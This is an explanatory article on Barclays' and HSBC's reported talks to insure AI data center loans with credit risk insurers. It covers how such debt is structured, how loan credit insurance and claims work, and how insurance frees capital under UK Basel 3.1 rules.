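# HSBC and Barclays seek credit insurance for AI data center debt

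## What is data center debt, and what do banks risk by lending it?

Data center debt is money that companies borrow to pay for the buildings, power equipment and chips that artificial intelligence runs on. Banks often lend the first of this money while a site is still under construction. In late October 2026, the British banks Barclays and HSBC were asking insurance companies to take on some of the risk. HSBC was in early talks to insure a series of loans, some of them for AI infrastructure, and Barclays wanted to insure more than $10 billion of such credit, according to *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026). No report so far shows that either bank has bought a policy.

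Morgan Stanley estimates that the world will spend about $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, and that roughly $1.5 trillion of it will have to come from outside investors and lenders (cited in Callahan, 2026, *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*).

### From a power contract to a repaid loan

A developer first needs land and electricity, and electricity is usually harder to get. Projects built in 2022 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, up from less than three in 2008, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026). The developer can sign a contract with a utility or, as White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* explains, pay a power company to build generating capacity just for the site.

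One example is a large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, owned by a joint venture of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, the developer Crusoe and a smaller company, Primary Digital Infrastructure. In January 2025 Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, announced a $2.3 billion construction loan, arranged by JPMorgan Chase, for a first phase of 206 megawatts (data centers are measured by the power they can draw). A big cloud company had already taken the whole phase on a long lease, according to the firm's *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). A half-built data center earns nothing, so the bank relies mostly on the rent promised in that lease.

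The Abilene loan comes to about $11 million per megawatt. Cleary Gottlieb put the cost of a data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt without computers and $21 million to $31 million with them. The loan therefore probably paid for the building and its power equipment, not the chips. That would be typical, since most AI debt so far has funded buildings and facilities, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

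Four months later, a group of lenders led by JPMorgan lent another $7.1 billion for the second phase. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) describes that phase as leased to the software and cloud company Oracle. Bisnow, a property news site, puts the phase's total debt and equity at $11.6 billion. If the loan was all of the debt, the owners put in about $4.5 billion. This equity protects the lenders because the owners lose their money first if the campus turns out to be worth less than it cost. The first two buildings began operating in September 2025, and *DC deals go short* (2026), from the project finance magazine PFI, gave mid-2026 as the expected date for the rest.

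Once a building is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the riskiest period is over and the owner can seek cheaper, longer-term debt. Lawyers call this new debt a "take-out" because it takes the construction lender out of the deal. In April 2026 QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, sold $4.6 billion of bonds on a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, where Microsoft is a tenant. Part of the money refinanced the site's credit facilities (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The bonds paid 1.375 percentage points more than US government debt.

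Some debt never needs a take-out. Capacity, a trade publication, describes notes that are fully repaid over the term of the lease by the tenant's rent, which goes straight into a "lockbox", an account reserved for the lenders. Other loans leave a large final payment, or "balloon", which the owner can rarely make without borrowing again. Repayment of those loans therefore depends on credit markets years from now. Asthana (2026), in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing*, calls the refinancing assumptions in Asia unproven.

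### Who borrows, and whose income repays the lender

Two loans for nearly identical buildings can carry quite different risks, depending on who has promised to pay.

The safest borrower is a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. When it borrows in its own name, the lender has a claim on the whole company's income, so one disappointing data center would hardly affect repayment. Hyperscalers have mostly borrowed this way by selling bonds, including more than $100 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

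But hyperscalers increasingly rent data centers. Investors set up a separate company for a single campus, and that company borrows the money. The hyperscaler signs a long lease and may take a minority stake. Lending to such a company, mainly against the income from its one project, is called project finance. It keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but if the rent stops, the lender usually can't pursue the owners' other assets.

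How much protection the tenant gives lenders depends on the contracts. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) sorts recent bond deals by how their leases and guarantees are written. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a financially strong tenant leased the site directly, and the lease is guaranteed and starts on a fixed date, so the bonds' rating follows the tenant's. If the tenant has no credit rating, or the hyperscaler's guarantee begins only when the rent does, the rating follows the project, and bondholders bear the risk that the building is finished late. The length of the lease also matters, because rating agencies give little or no value to a renewal the tenant can refuse. A common term is 15 years.

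Developers such as QTS build data centers and lease them out, so their lenders also depend on the tenants' rent. A small developer with a first-rate tenant is still not a first-rate borrower. Cipher Digital offered about 6.25% on $810 million of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) to finish the building at a Texas site that Amazon will lease for 15 years, according to The Next Web's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*.

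Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out computing capacity for AI and borrow heavily to build it. A neocloud may take out the loan itself or be a tenant in the borrower's building. Neoclouds earn their income from startups, research labs and other businesses, so a bank that lends to a neocloud's landlord ultimately depends on customers it has never dealt with. Cleary Gottlieb advises investors in such deals to get a guarantee from a parent company or a hyperscaler, or else to work out how much rent another tenant would pay for the building.

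### The forms the debt takes

The simplest form of data center debt is a loan from one bank to one project company. Banks syndicate loans that are too large for one lender, which means that several banks sign a single loan agreement and each lends part of the money. Mason (2026), who studied US property records for S&P Global, found that eleven lenders shared a $6.92 billion loan to QTS in December 2025, and estimated that all loans on US data centers that year totaled $121.91 billion. The average loan was $1.2 billion but the median was only $40 million, so a small number of very large loans account for most of the lending.

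A bond divides the debt into pieces that investors can trade, and the buyers are mostly insurers, pension funds and asset managers. Developers of single-tenant AI sites often sell bonds before the building is complete. Asset-backed securities (ABS) generally come later. The owner moves a group of finished, leased data centers into a separate entity, which sells bonds and uses the rents to pay investors. Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) are more often backed by a single building or campus, and more often end with a balloon payment. Callahan, citing figures from Barclays researchers, reports that ABS and CMBS together grew from $4 billion in 2020 to $61 billion in 2026. Bisnow reports that owners typically use these bonds to pay off construction debt, so selling them is one of the main ways to repay a bank that lent at the start.

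Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The funds move faster and accept terms a bank might refuse, for example on construction risk, but they charge more, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom*. Banks still bear some risk when a fund makes the loan because, as BIS noted, they also provide funding lines to the project companies that borrow from private lenders.

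### Why a bank commits more than it means to keep

A developer needs the full sum committed before it orders a billion-dollar building. It wants that commitment on fixed terms, from a few banks it can negotiate with privately. Banks compete for the role because it earns them fees and a place in the next deal. They promise the whole amount, then bring in other lenders and sell down their own share over the following months.

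In November 2025, about 20 banks, led by Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), lent roughly $18 billion for a data center campus in New Mexico. The next step was to sell the debt on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

Lead banks promise to lend before they have sold the loans on, so if buyers lose interest, they are left holding far more debt than they planned. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported in September 2025 that JPMorgan and MUFG were leading a package of about $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The two banks then spent months trying to spread the debt more widely, and some banks tried to sell their loans at a discount, according to a Financial Times story that The Decoder summarized. A bank that sells $1 billion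 of loans at 97 cents on the dollar immediately loses $30 million, even if the borrower later repays in full.

### What a default costs

A borrower defaults when it fails to pay on time or breaks the loan agreement in another way that the agreement counts as a default. The bank rarely loses the whole loan, because it can take over the building and sell it or find a new tenant. The share of the loan it still fails to recover is the *loss given default*. For a data center, that share depends heavily on whether anyone else wants the building.

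Before any of this happens, a bank estimates an average:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. As an illustration, a bank might hold $200 million of a project loan with a 2% chance of default in a given year and a 40% loss given default. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $200 million, or $1.6 million a year. If the bank earns 2 percentage points more on the loan than it pays for its own funding, it takes in $4 million a year, and the loan looks profitable.

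The $1.6 million loss is an average. In most years the bank loses nothing on this loan, but in a year when the borrower defaults, it loses $80 million, which is 20 years of that margin.

The bank has to absorb the $80 million loss without passing it on to depositors. A bank lends mostly other people's money, which it must pay back in full even if its borrowers don't repay. Rules therefore require it to fund part of every loan with money from its shareholders, who have no right to be repaid. This money is called regulatory capital. Interest income is supposed to cover the losses a bank expects, and capital is meant to cover the rest. The Bank of England describes the aim of one such requirement as giving banks "capacity to absorb unexpected future shocks" without cutting back their lending. Capital is expensive because shareholders want a higher return than depositors do. The capital behind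 one loan also can't support another.

The cushion works best when loans default at different times. Suppose the bank has 50 loans like the one above, $10 billion in all. On average, one defaults each year and costs $80 million, which the margin on the other 49 easily covers. If the borrowers are in unrelated businesses, such as shipping, hospitals and toll roads, most years will look roughly like that average. If all 50 are data centers that depend on the same demand for AI, the bank may see no defaults for nine years and then ten in the tenth, for a loss of $800 million that year. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a bank that tracked only that figure would miss the difference.

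International rules therefore generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or one group of connected borrowers, at a quarter of its core capital. Banks also set their own limits for whole industries. Both limits are hard to apply to data centers, because the borrower is often a shell company and the bank's risk depends on the tenant. The New Mexico loan and the Texas and Wisconsin package had different project companies as borrowers, but all three sites were tied to Oracle, and MUFG was a lead bank on both deals. The connections can also extend beyond one tenant. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

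The Decoder reports that individual banks were already reaching their internal limits on data center lending. A bank at its limit has to turn down the next loan, even a good one, or get someone else to take on part of the risk of its existing loans.

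## What did Barclays and HSBC set out to do?

Almost all public information about the two banks' plans comes from two stories that Bloomberg published in the last week of October 2026. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) described Barclays' search for insurance, and Duarte and Baigorri then reported on HSBC. Both banks were still finding out what insurers would cover.

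| | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Debt for AI infrastructure; borrowers not public | A series of project finance loans, some of them for AI infrastructure |
| Amount | More than $10 billion | Not public |
| Share of the risk for insurers | More than 50% on some of the loans | Not public |
| Stage | Exploratory talks | Preliminary talks, after an earlier sounding on data center loans alone |
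| Purpose | Room for more lending, according to Bloomberg | Normal portfolio management, according to the bank |
| The bank's response | No comment | Called its data center exposure small |

### Barclays

Barclays had spent several weeks gauging insurers' interest in covering the loans, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg. The bank had not yet decided how much cover to buy, or when. It declined to comment, so these details come only from Bloomberg's sources.

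The $10 billion is the amount of debt, and insurers would take on only part of the risk. Barclays wanted them to cover more than 50% of the credit risk on some of the loans, according to the version of the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted. If insurers covered half of every loan in a $10 billion portfolio, they and Barclays would each be exposed to $5 billion. The real split could be quite different, because Bloomberg did not report how many loans "some" meant or how much of the risk Barclays wanted insurers to cover on the rest. The 50% figure is also less certain than the other details because it came from only one of Bloomberg's sources.

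It isn't clear what kind of loans these are, either. Bloomberg calls some of them "facilities", a banking term for agreements that often let a borrower draw money in stages, up to a limit. Barclays may therefore have promised part of the $10 billion but not yet lent it. Bloomberg also doesn't identify the borrowers, which could be hyperscalers or shell companies that each own one unfinished data center campus.

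Barclays' $10 billion is large even for this market, equal to about 8% of the $122 billion in US data center loans that S&P Global estimated for 2025 from property records. In the Asia-Pacific region, data center loans came to only about $29 billion between the start of 2025 and the end of August 2026, according to *باركليز* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. If all $10 billion were in that region, Barclays would have made more than a third of those loans, so much of the debt is probably elsewhere.

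Duarte and Shaw don't give a total for the bank's data center lending. That total is probably at least the $10 billion, since a bank has little reason to insure loans it neither holds nor expects to make.

Duarte and Shaw write that Barclays wanted to create capacity for more lending while hyperscalers' need for money was soaring. Barclays did not confirm this. About eight weeks earlier, however, Andrew Ashman, who leads the Barclays team that arranges syndicated loans in Asia-Pacific, had described a similar problem in an interview, saying that banks in the region were reporting very high exposure to data centers. He expected them to favor borrowers they already knew or deals that paid more, الاقتصادية reported on September 1. Ashman was talking about lenders in general, and his remarks don't show how much Barclays itself had lent, but they make the reported motive more plausible.

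### HSBC

HSBC had first asked insurers about a portfolio that contained only data center loans. By late October it was discussing a series of project finance loans with them, only some of which were for AI infrastructure. Duarte and Baigorri don't explain the change. Insurers may have been reluctant to take on so much data center risk, since several were already close to their limits for it. A mixed group of loans would be easier to accept because they are less likely to default all at once. Or HSBC may have had other project loans it wanted to insure.

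The size and price of the cover and the names of the insurers are not public, according to Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026). Duarte and Baigorri mention more than $1 billion of data center loans at HSBC, but that figure refers to a separate plan for a significant risk transfer (SRT), a deal in which investors would take the first losses on the portfolio. It is unclear whether any of those loans were also part of the insurance talks.

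Unlike Barclays, HSBC responded to Bloomberg's questions. A representative said that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. This comes close to confirming the talks, since the representative explained the plans and, as far as Bloomberg reported, didn't deny them. In September, an HSBC spokesperson had declined to comment on the risk transfer, according to *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

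HSBC's chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, also played down the bank's role in this market. On an October 27 earnings call, she said HSBC was "not a big player at all" in data center lending in the US, or in Asia, and that "this is not a significant part of our growth story". She spoke before Bloomberg published its HSBC story. The remarks that Duarte and Baigorri quote cover only the US and Asia, not Europe, and include no dollar figure.

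Still, "small" is a believable description. In its notice of the call, HSBC (2026) put its total assets at $3,445 billion at the end of September. A $1 billion portfolio is about 0.03% of that, and even $20 billion of data center loans would be less than 0.6%. An exposure this small relative to total assets can still be worth insuring, because a few very large loans can use up a bank's internal limit.

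Taken at face value, the two banks had different aims. Barclays wanted to keep growing in AI lending, while HSBC described routine management of a business that it did not expect to drive its growth. The difference may be smaller in practice, because HSBC can use any capital that insurance frees up for new loans of any kind. HSBC could therefore also have been making room to lend, though not necessarily to data centers.

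### How firm the evidence is

Esteban Duarte co-wrote both Bloomberg stories, so they are not fully independent. Other coverage adds little confirmation. Beinsure, for example, based its account of the HSBC talks on Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg doesn't say whether its sources worked for the banks, insurers or brokers, each of whom would see a different part of the negotiations. An insurer would know what a bank had asked it to cover, but might not know whether the bank seriously intended to buy.

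The trade-press reprints are dated October 29 and 30, but Bloomberg may have published the originals slightly earlier. Insurance Journal posted the Barclays story on the morning of Thursday, October 29. Duarte and Shaw quote an investor's remark from "Monday", October 26, so the original must have appeared between those dates. The HSBC story came out after Kaur's call on Tuesday, October 27, and no later than October 29, when Beinsure linked to it. Duarte and Baigorri mention the search at Barclays, which suggests the Barclays story came first.

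None of this amounts to a purchase. An insurer open to covering data center loans can still turn down a particular borrower, or ask for a premium that would wipe out the bank's profit on the loan. The bank can also decide to keep the risk. The people who described HSBC's talks to Duarte and Baigorri warned that the talks might not lead to any deals. Banks don't usually announce individual credit insurance policies, so the lack of an announcement would be only weak evidence that the talks had failed.

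## How does credit insurance on a bank loan work?

A bank that buys credit risk insurance pays premiums to one or more insurers, which pay the bank an agreed percentage of its loss if a named borrower doesn't repay. The cover applies to specific loans, as Duarte and Baigorri note, so a bank can insure one data center loan without insuring the next.

Banks have traditionally kept these policies confidential, so the best available guide is a model policy for loans to a single borrower. A group of banks, insurers, brokers and law firms drafted it, according to the Loan Market Association's *LMA publishes a model form CRI policy document* (2022). TXF's *Tutti frutti available as LMA inks credit insurance model contract* (2022) reports that the work took more than two years. Insurers then added their own notes on market practice in the Lloyd's Market Association's *IUA/LMA User Guide to LMA Credit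 Risk Insurance Policy* (2022). The model has many blanks and optional clauses for the parties to negotiate, so a real policy on a data center loan could differ from it in important ways.

### Arranging the cover

A bank usually goes to a broker, who approaches insurers. The bank supplies documents about the borrower and the loan. Insurers then do their own credit analysis and use their own pricing models, according to IUA (2019), the trade association for international insurers in London.

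Several insurers often share the cover on a large loan. Each takes a percentage, called its "written line", and owes the bank only that percentage of a claim. If an insurer with a 20% line goes bankrupt, the others don't have to make up its share, so the bank cares about each insurer's financial strength. The model policy suggests a minimum credit rating of A- and allows the bank to end one insurer's part of the cover while keeping the rest.

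The bank always keeps some of the risk. In mid-2025, banks had insured an average of 43.5% of the loans on which they used this cover, according to the *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026) by IACPM, an association of people who manage banks' loan portfolios. Barclays reportedly wanted to insure more than 50% of some of its loans, which is above average but well within what insurers will cover. According to the insurers' notes to the model policy, insurers often bear 90% of the cost of pursuing a borrower. Since banks and insurers split those costs in the same proportions as the loss, some policies must cover 90% of the loan.

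The bank also promises to keep a minimum share of the loan uninsured and unhedged, so that it still has a reason to lend carefully. If insurers cover 60% of a loan and the minimum is 10%, the bank can pass on at most another 30% by other means. This limit could matter to HSBC, which was also planning a significant risk transfer on data center loans. If the same loan were in both deals, the bank would have to leave the minimum share out of the transfer. The model policy does allow hedges against a whole industry, as long as they don't name the insured loan and the team that made the loan isn't involved.

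The bank remains the *lender of record*, the party the loan agreement names as lender. It collects the interest, votes on changes to the loan and keeps its claim on the building. *Non-payment insurance* (York, Blackburn and O'Leary, 2018) explains that a policyholder must have an "insurable interest", which typically means owning the asset. A bank that had sold the whole loan would have no loss to claim for. Insurers also benefit, because they have no contract with the borrower and need the bank to pursue the borrower after a default.

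### What the bank must disclose, and when it needs consent

Insurers depend on the bank for much of what they know about the loan. Before cover starts, the bank must disclose anything that would influence an insurer's decision to take the risk. Under English law, this is the duty of fair presentation. The model policy limits it to what the bank's "deal team" knows, or should have learned from its usual checks. According to the insurers' notes, a narrow definition of this team could leave out the staff who review credit or handle troubled loans, and they may know the most about a borrower's problems.

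Confidentiality could be an obstacle for data center loans. Repayment depends on the tenant's lease, and a tenant may not want outsiders to read it. The model policy doesn't require a bank to break a confidentiality agreement, but the bank must make a reasonable effort to get permission to share the document and, if the law allows, tell the insurers that it exists. If the bank doesn't get permission, the insurers have to decide whether to cover the loan without reading the lease.

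After the policy begins, the bank needs the insurers' written consent for any important change to the loan agreement. It also needs their consent to give the borrower more time to pay. For example, if a data center campus is six months behind schedule and its owner asks to postpone the first repayment, the bank has to ask its insurers before agreeing.

This is harder when many banks share a loan, because the other lenders can outvote the insured bank. The model policy protects a bank that loses such a vote. But if the bank amends the loan by choice without the insurer's consent, or hedges the share it promised to keep, insurers can reduce or refuse a claim even if the breach had nothing to do with the loss.

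The standard exclusions mostly concern the bank's conduct. Insurers don't pay for losses caused by the bank's fraud or crimes, its material breach of the loan documents or its own insolvency. An optional exclusion covers nuclear contamination and chemical or biological weapons. According to York and colleagues, a policy may also exclude losses the bank could have expected from facts it knew when it bought the cover.

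None of these exclusions would apply if a borrower defaulted because construction ran late, its tenant left or demand for AI fell, so the model policy would cover all three cases. But the parties can add exclusions, and an insurer worried about AI could ask for one.

### From a missed payment to a shared recovery

A claim can begin with a single missed payment. The bank notifies its insurers, usually within 30 days, and later sends a "proof of loss" showing what the borrower owed and paid. Meanwhile, a waiting period gives the borrower time to pay or the lenders time to agree on a new schedule. The bank doesn't have to sue the borrower or sell the building before it claims.

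York and colleagues described waiting periods of 30 to 60 days in 2018, though some were longer. The insurers' 2022 notes give 180 days as the norm for deciding a claim. That deadline moves back if the insurers need more information, so missing documents can delay the decision.

For each claim, the basic formula is:

payment = (amount due − amount already received or recovered) × insured percentage

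The insurers' total payments can't exceed the policy's limit. The model policy can cover interest as well as principal, but insurers usually don't cover late fees or the extra interest a borrower owes after defaulting.

The "amount due" depends on whether the whole loan has become payable. After a default, lenders can usually demand all of it at once, which bankers call *acceleration*. Under the model policy, the bank must consult the insurers before it accelerates the loan. The insurers can then choose to treat the whole loan as due and pay their full share, or to pay on the dates in the original loan agreement.

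In a hypothetical example, a bank lends $500 million to a data center company, and insurers cover 60% of the loan. The borrower is due to repay $100 million a year for five years, but it misses the first payment and the bank accelerates the loan, making the full balance due immediately. Two years after the default, the bank sells the building and recovers $325 million, or 65% of the loan.

The loss is $175 million. Insurers bear 60% of it, or $105 million, and the bank bears $70 million. The table leaves out interest, premiums and legal costs, and assumes insurers take six months to pay each claim.

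| Months after default | If insurers treat the whole loan as due | If insurers follow the original schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Insurers pay the bank $300 million | Insurers pay the bank $60 million |
| 18 | No payment | Insurers pay the bank $60 million |
| 24: the building is sold for $325 million | Insurers receive $195 million; the bank keeps $130 million | Insurers receive $78 million; the bank keeps $247 million |
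| 30, 42 and 54 | No payment | Insurers pay the bank $21 million each time |
| Insurers' final loss | $105 million | $105 million |
| Bank's final loss | $70 million | $70 million |

In the first case, the insurers initially pay 60% of the full $500 million because nobody yet knows what the building will sell for. They get part of that money back after the sale, so their initial payment is almost three times their final loss.

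In the second case, the sale proceeds count equally toward all five installments, at $65 million each. Insurers have already paid claims on two installments, so they receive 60% of the $130 million for those two. The other $195 million goes to the bank and reduces each of its three remaining claims from $60 million to $21 million.

The bank's final loss is the same either way, but just before the sale it still has to fund a shortfall itself, of $200 million in the first case and $380 million in the second. The difference between the two cases could be even larger for a loan with a large balloon payment at the end, because insurers who followed the original schedule might not owe most of their money for years.

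Once insurers have paid, they take over the bank's rights against the borrower for the part of the loan they paid for, which is called *subrogation*. Any money recovered later first covers the costs of collecting it. The bank and the insurers then split the rest according to their shares of the loss, as in the table, so the bank can't apply the first dollars from the building to its own 40%.

### What the cover costs

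The bank pays premiums for the life of the loan, and insurers commonly set them as a share of the bank's lending margin over its own cost of funding. The margin is a convenient starting point because it already includes the bank's price for the borrower's risk, though insurers still have to judge whether that price is right.

Suppose the bank in the example earns a margin of 2 percentage points. While the full $500 million is outstanding, that comes to $10 million a year, including $6 million from the part that insurers cover. If the insurers charge half of that $6 million, the premium is $3 million a year, or 1% of the $300 million they have at risk. The bank keeps $7 million a year and 40% of the credit risk. All these figures, including the one-half share, are illustrative.

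If the chance of default is 2% a year and lenders would lose 35% of the loan, the insurers' expected loss is:

0.02 × 0.35 × $300 million = $2.1 million a year

A $3 million premium would leave the insurers $900,000 a year for expenses and profit. If competition pushed their share of the margin down to 35%, the premium would just cover the expected loss. An insurer might still sell at that price if it thought the borrower was safer than these numbers imply, or if it badly wanted the business.

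The insurance costs the bank $3 million, more than the $2.1 million average loss it covers, but it also protects the bank from a single loss of up to $300 million and can free up capital and room under its internal limits. In the IACPM survey, 91% of respondents ranked more lending capacity within their internal credit limits among their top three reasons for buying cover.

A policy usually fixes the cost in advance. Insurers typically can't raise the premium if the borrower weakens, and can cancel only if the bank stops paying it, according to a 2016 letter from the Financial Markets Law Committee that York and colleagues quote. After a successful claim, the bank normally has to pay the remaining premiums due under the policy, and insurers may agree to deduct them from the payout.

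Credit insurance prices were falling in early 2026. The *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026) from Gallagher, a large insurance broker, reported in March that prices as a share of bank margins were often well below historic levels, partly because a growing number of insurers were competing. In January, the reinsurance broker Howden Re had described a similar trend, with prices for more standardized risks down 10 to 20 "points" from their highs after the pandemic, though it did not define a point.

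Reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on some of their own risk, was also getting cheaper. In a common type of contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses and pays the insurer a commission. Howden Re reported that these commissions rose moderately at the January 2026 renewals, which lowers the cost to insurers of offering cover.

These trends are probably a poor guide to the price Barclays or HSBC would pay. They describe the whole market, and the sharpest falls were for standardized risks. A loan of several hundred million dollars on an unfinished AI campus is not a standardized risk, and some insurers are close to their limits for data centers. Gallagher and Howden Re also make money by arranging insurance, so they have a reason to present the market as attractive to buyers.

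### How it differs from other insurance

Data centers already carry a lot of insurance, but most of it covers physical damage and the income lost because of it. Property insurance pays to repair or replace a building after a fire or storm. Construction policies do the same for a site still being built, and can include "delay in start-up" cover for income lost when damage postpones the opening. Business interruption insurance replaces income lost when damage stops a data center from operating.

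These policies normally don't pay if a tenant goes bankrupt and nothing is wrong with the building. But a lender with credit insurance could claim if the lost rent caused its borrower to miss a payment.

Barclays couldn't use insurance for physical damage to cover its loans against default, even though the amounts available are large. Willis, another broker, put worldwide capacity for large data center risks at up to $15 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance*. Insurance Journal's *Marsh Risk Expands Nimbus Facility for Major Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the broker Marsh offers construction cover of up to $2.7 billion per project, including delay and business interruption.

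Property insurance and credit insurance affect each other. If a fire stops the rent but the property insurers pay promptly, the borrower may never miss a loan payment. If the damage exceeds the property cover, the borrower may default, and the credit insurers could end up covering part of the loss from the fire.

The largest data centers may be underinsured. Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026) describes developers who want $10 billion of cover for projects worth about $30 billion, not counting the chips. The law firm puts the construction insurance market's usual maximum at $4 billion to $4.5 billion. A credit insurer therefore has good reason to check the borrower's property insurance before covering the loan.

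Trade credit insurance is more like credit insurance on a loan, since it also pays when someone fails to pay a debt. The buyer is usually a company waiting for customers to pay their invoices for goods or services. The terms can be similar too. The *Specimen multi contract Export Insurance Policy* from UK Export Finance, the British government's export credit agency, also has an insured percentage and a waiting period. But an invoice is usually due within months, while a data center loan may last for years and depend on a building that doesn't exist yet.

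Trade credit insurance is also a much bigger business. Members of ICISA, an international association of credit insurers, covered more than €3 trillion of unpaid invoices in 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Six reasons businesses use trade credit insurance and surety*. Insurers classify data center loans as *non-trade credit* because the loans don't finance a sale of goods. Gallagher notes that many insurers can offer different amounts of cover for trade and non-trade loans, so an insurer with a large trade business may have less room for data centers.

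### Who sells it, and how large the business is

Three kinds of firms sell credit insurance to banks. Large commercial insurers such as Liberty and AXIS use their own capital. Others, including Brit, Canopius and Chaucer, run syndicates at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors back insurance policies. Specialist agencies, known as managing general agents, choose the risks and negotiate the terms, but other insurers provide the capital and pay the claims. A bank that buys through an agency therefore needs to know which insurers would pay its claims.

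IACPM's survey of 42 banks and four development banks provides the best figures on the size of the business. These institutions had insured $191 billion of loans by the end of 2024, up from $130 billion in 2019. The total then barely grew, reaching $192 billion in June 2025. The whole market is larger, because the survey covers only the institutions that took part.

The total also leaves out insurance on slices of significant risk transfers, a much smaller business. Nadeau, a reporter at the credit news service Octus, put the insured slices at €10.9 billion at the end of 2025, citing a separate IACPM survey.

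Banks in the European Union held 65% of the insured total in June 2025, and none of the ten biggest users of credit insurance was based in the Americas. North American banks use it less because their capital rules make it less worthwhile, according to IACPM's *Global Banks Cite Credit Risk Insurance As One of The Most Important* (2026). That may be changing, since Howden Re reports that more US banks have begun to buy it.

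Insurers already cover many loans structured like data center debt. Project finance accounted for $28.2 billion of the insured total at the end of 2024. Of the insured amount, 46% was rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, and 32% was rated BB, just below it. The survey has no separate category for data centers, which could appear under project finance, corporate loans or commercial real estate.

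Barclays' plan would be large by these standards. Insuring half of the $10 billion would add less than 3% to the total cover in the survey, but about 18% to the cover on project finance. That half would also equal about a fifth of the roughly $25 billion that banks in Western Europe outside the EU, including British banks, had insured in June 2025.

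## How does insurance free a bank's capital?

A bank's required capital depends on how risky its assets are as well as how large they are. Regulators set a risk weight for each kind of loan, such as 20% for a very safe borrower or 100% for an ordinary one, and the bank multiplies each loan by its weight. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and its main capital ratio is:

capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

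Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the strongest form of capital, mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. A bank can raise its CET1 ratio by adding capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets, as insurance does.

If an insurer has promised to pay when the borrower doesn't, the bank loses money on the insured part of the loan only if both fail to pay. Capital rules partly account for this through substitution, which lets the bank use the insurer's risk weight instead of the borrower's for the insured part, as if it had lent that money to the insurer.

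Suppose 60% of the $500 million loan from the earlier example is insured. The borrower has a risk weight of 100%, and the insurers are rated highly enough for a weight of 20%.

Without insurance: $500 million × 100% = $500 million of risk-weighted assets

With insurance: ($200 million × 100%) + ($300 million × 20%) = $260 million

A bank that aims for a 13% capital ratio needs $65 million of capital for the uninsured loan and $33.8 million for the insured one. The $31.2 million difference could support another $240 million of loans with a 100% risk weight. The bank doesn't receive cash when it buys the policy, though. It has still lent $500 million and must borrow more to replace any capital it moves to other loans.

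### The weights in the new UK rules

British banks will soon calculate these figures under Basel 3.1, the UK version of international standards that regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published the final rules on January 20, 2026. Most of them take effect on January 1, 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The PRA had planned to start a year earlier but delayed because it was unclear what the United States would do, according to GTR's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*. Barclays and HSBC were in talks with insurers roughly two months before the new start date, so the new rules would apply for nearly the full term of any policy on a multi-year loan.

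Under the new PRA rulebook, the weight for a company with a credit rating, including an insurer, is 20% if the rating is AA- or better, 50% from A+ to A-, 75% in the BBB range and 100% in the BB range. The 20% in the example therefore applies only to an insurer rated AA- or better. The model policy's suggested minimum rating is A-, which carries a 50% weight. If all the insurers on the $500 million loan were in the A range, the bank would free $19.5 million of capital instead of $31.2 million.

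When several insurers share the cover, the bank applies a separate risk weight to each insurer's share. If an insurer's rating falls one notch, from AA- to A+, the risk weight on its share rises from 20% to 50%. If every insurer on the loan fell that far, the bank would need another $11.7 million of capital, even though the borrower was no riskier.

The borrower's risk weight can also differ from the 100% in the example. Project finance without its own credit rating is weighted at 130% before the project is operating, 100% afterward, and 80% if the operating project is of high quality. At 130%, insurance from firms rated AA- or better cuts risk-weighted assets from $650 million to $320 million and required capital from $84.5 million to $41.6 million. This frees $42.9 million, over a third more than at a 100% weight.

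The table shows how much capital the same 60% cover would free at different weights. The figures are based on a 13% capital ratio and a fully drawn loan.

| The loan | Its risk weight | Capital without insurance | Freed if insurers are rated AA- or better | Freed if insurers are rated A+ to A- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project with its own A rating | 50% | $32.5 million | $11.7 million | Nothing |
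| Operating project of high quality | 80% | $52 million | $23.4 million | $11.7 million |
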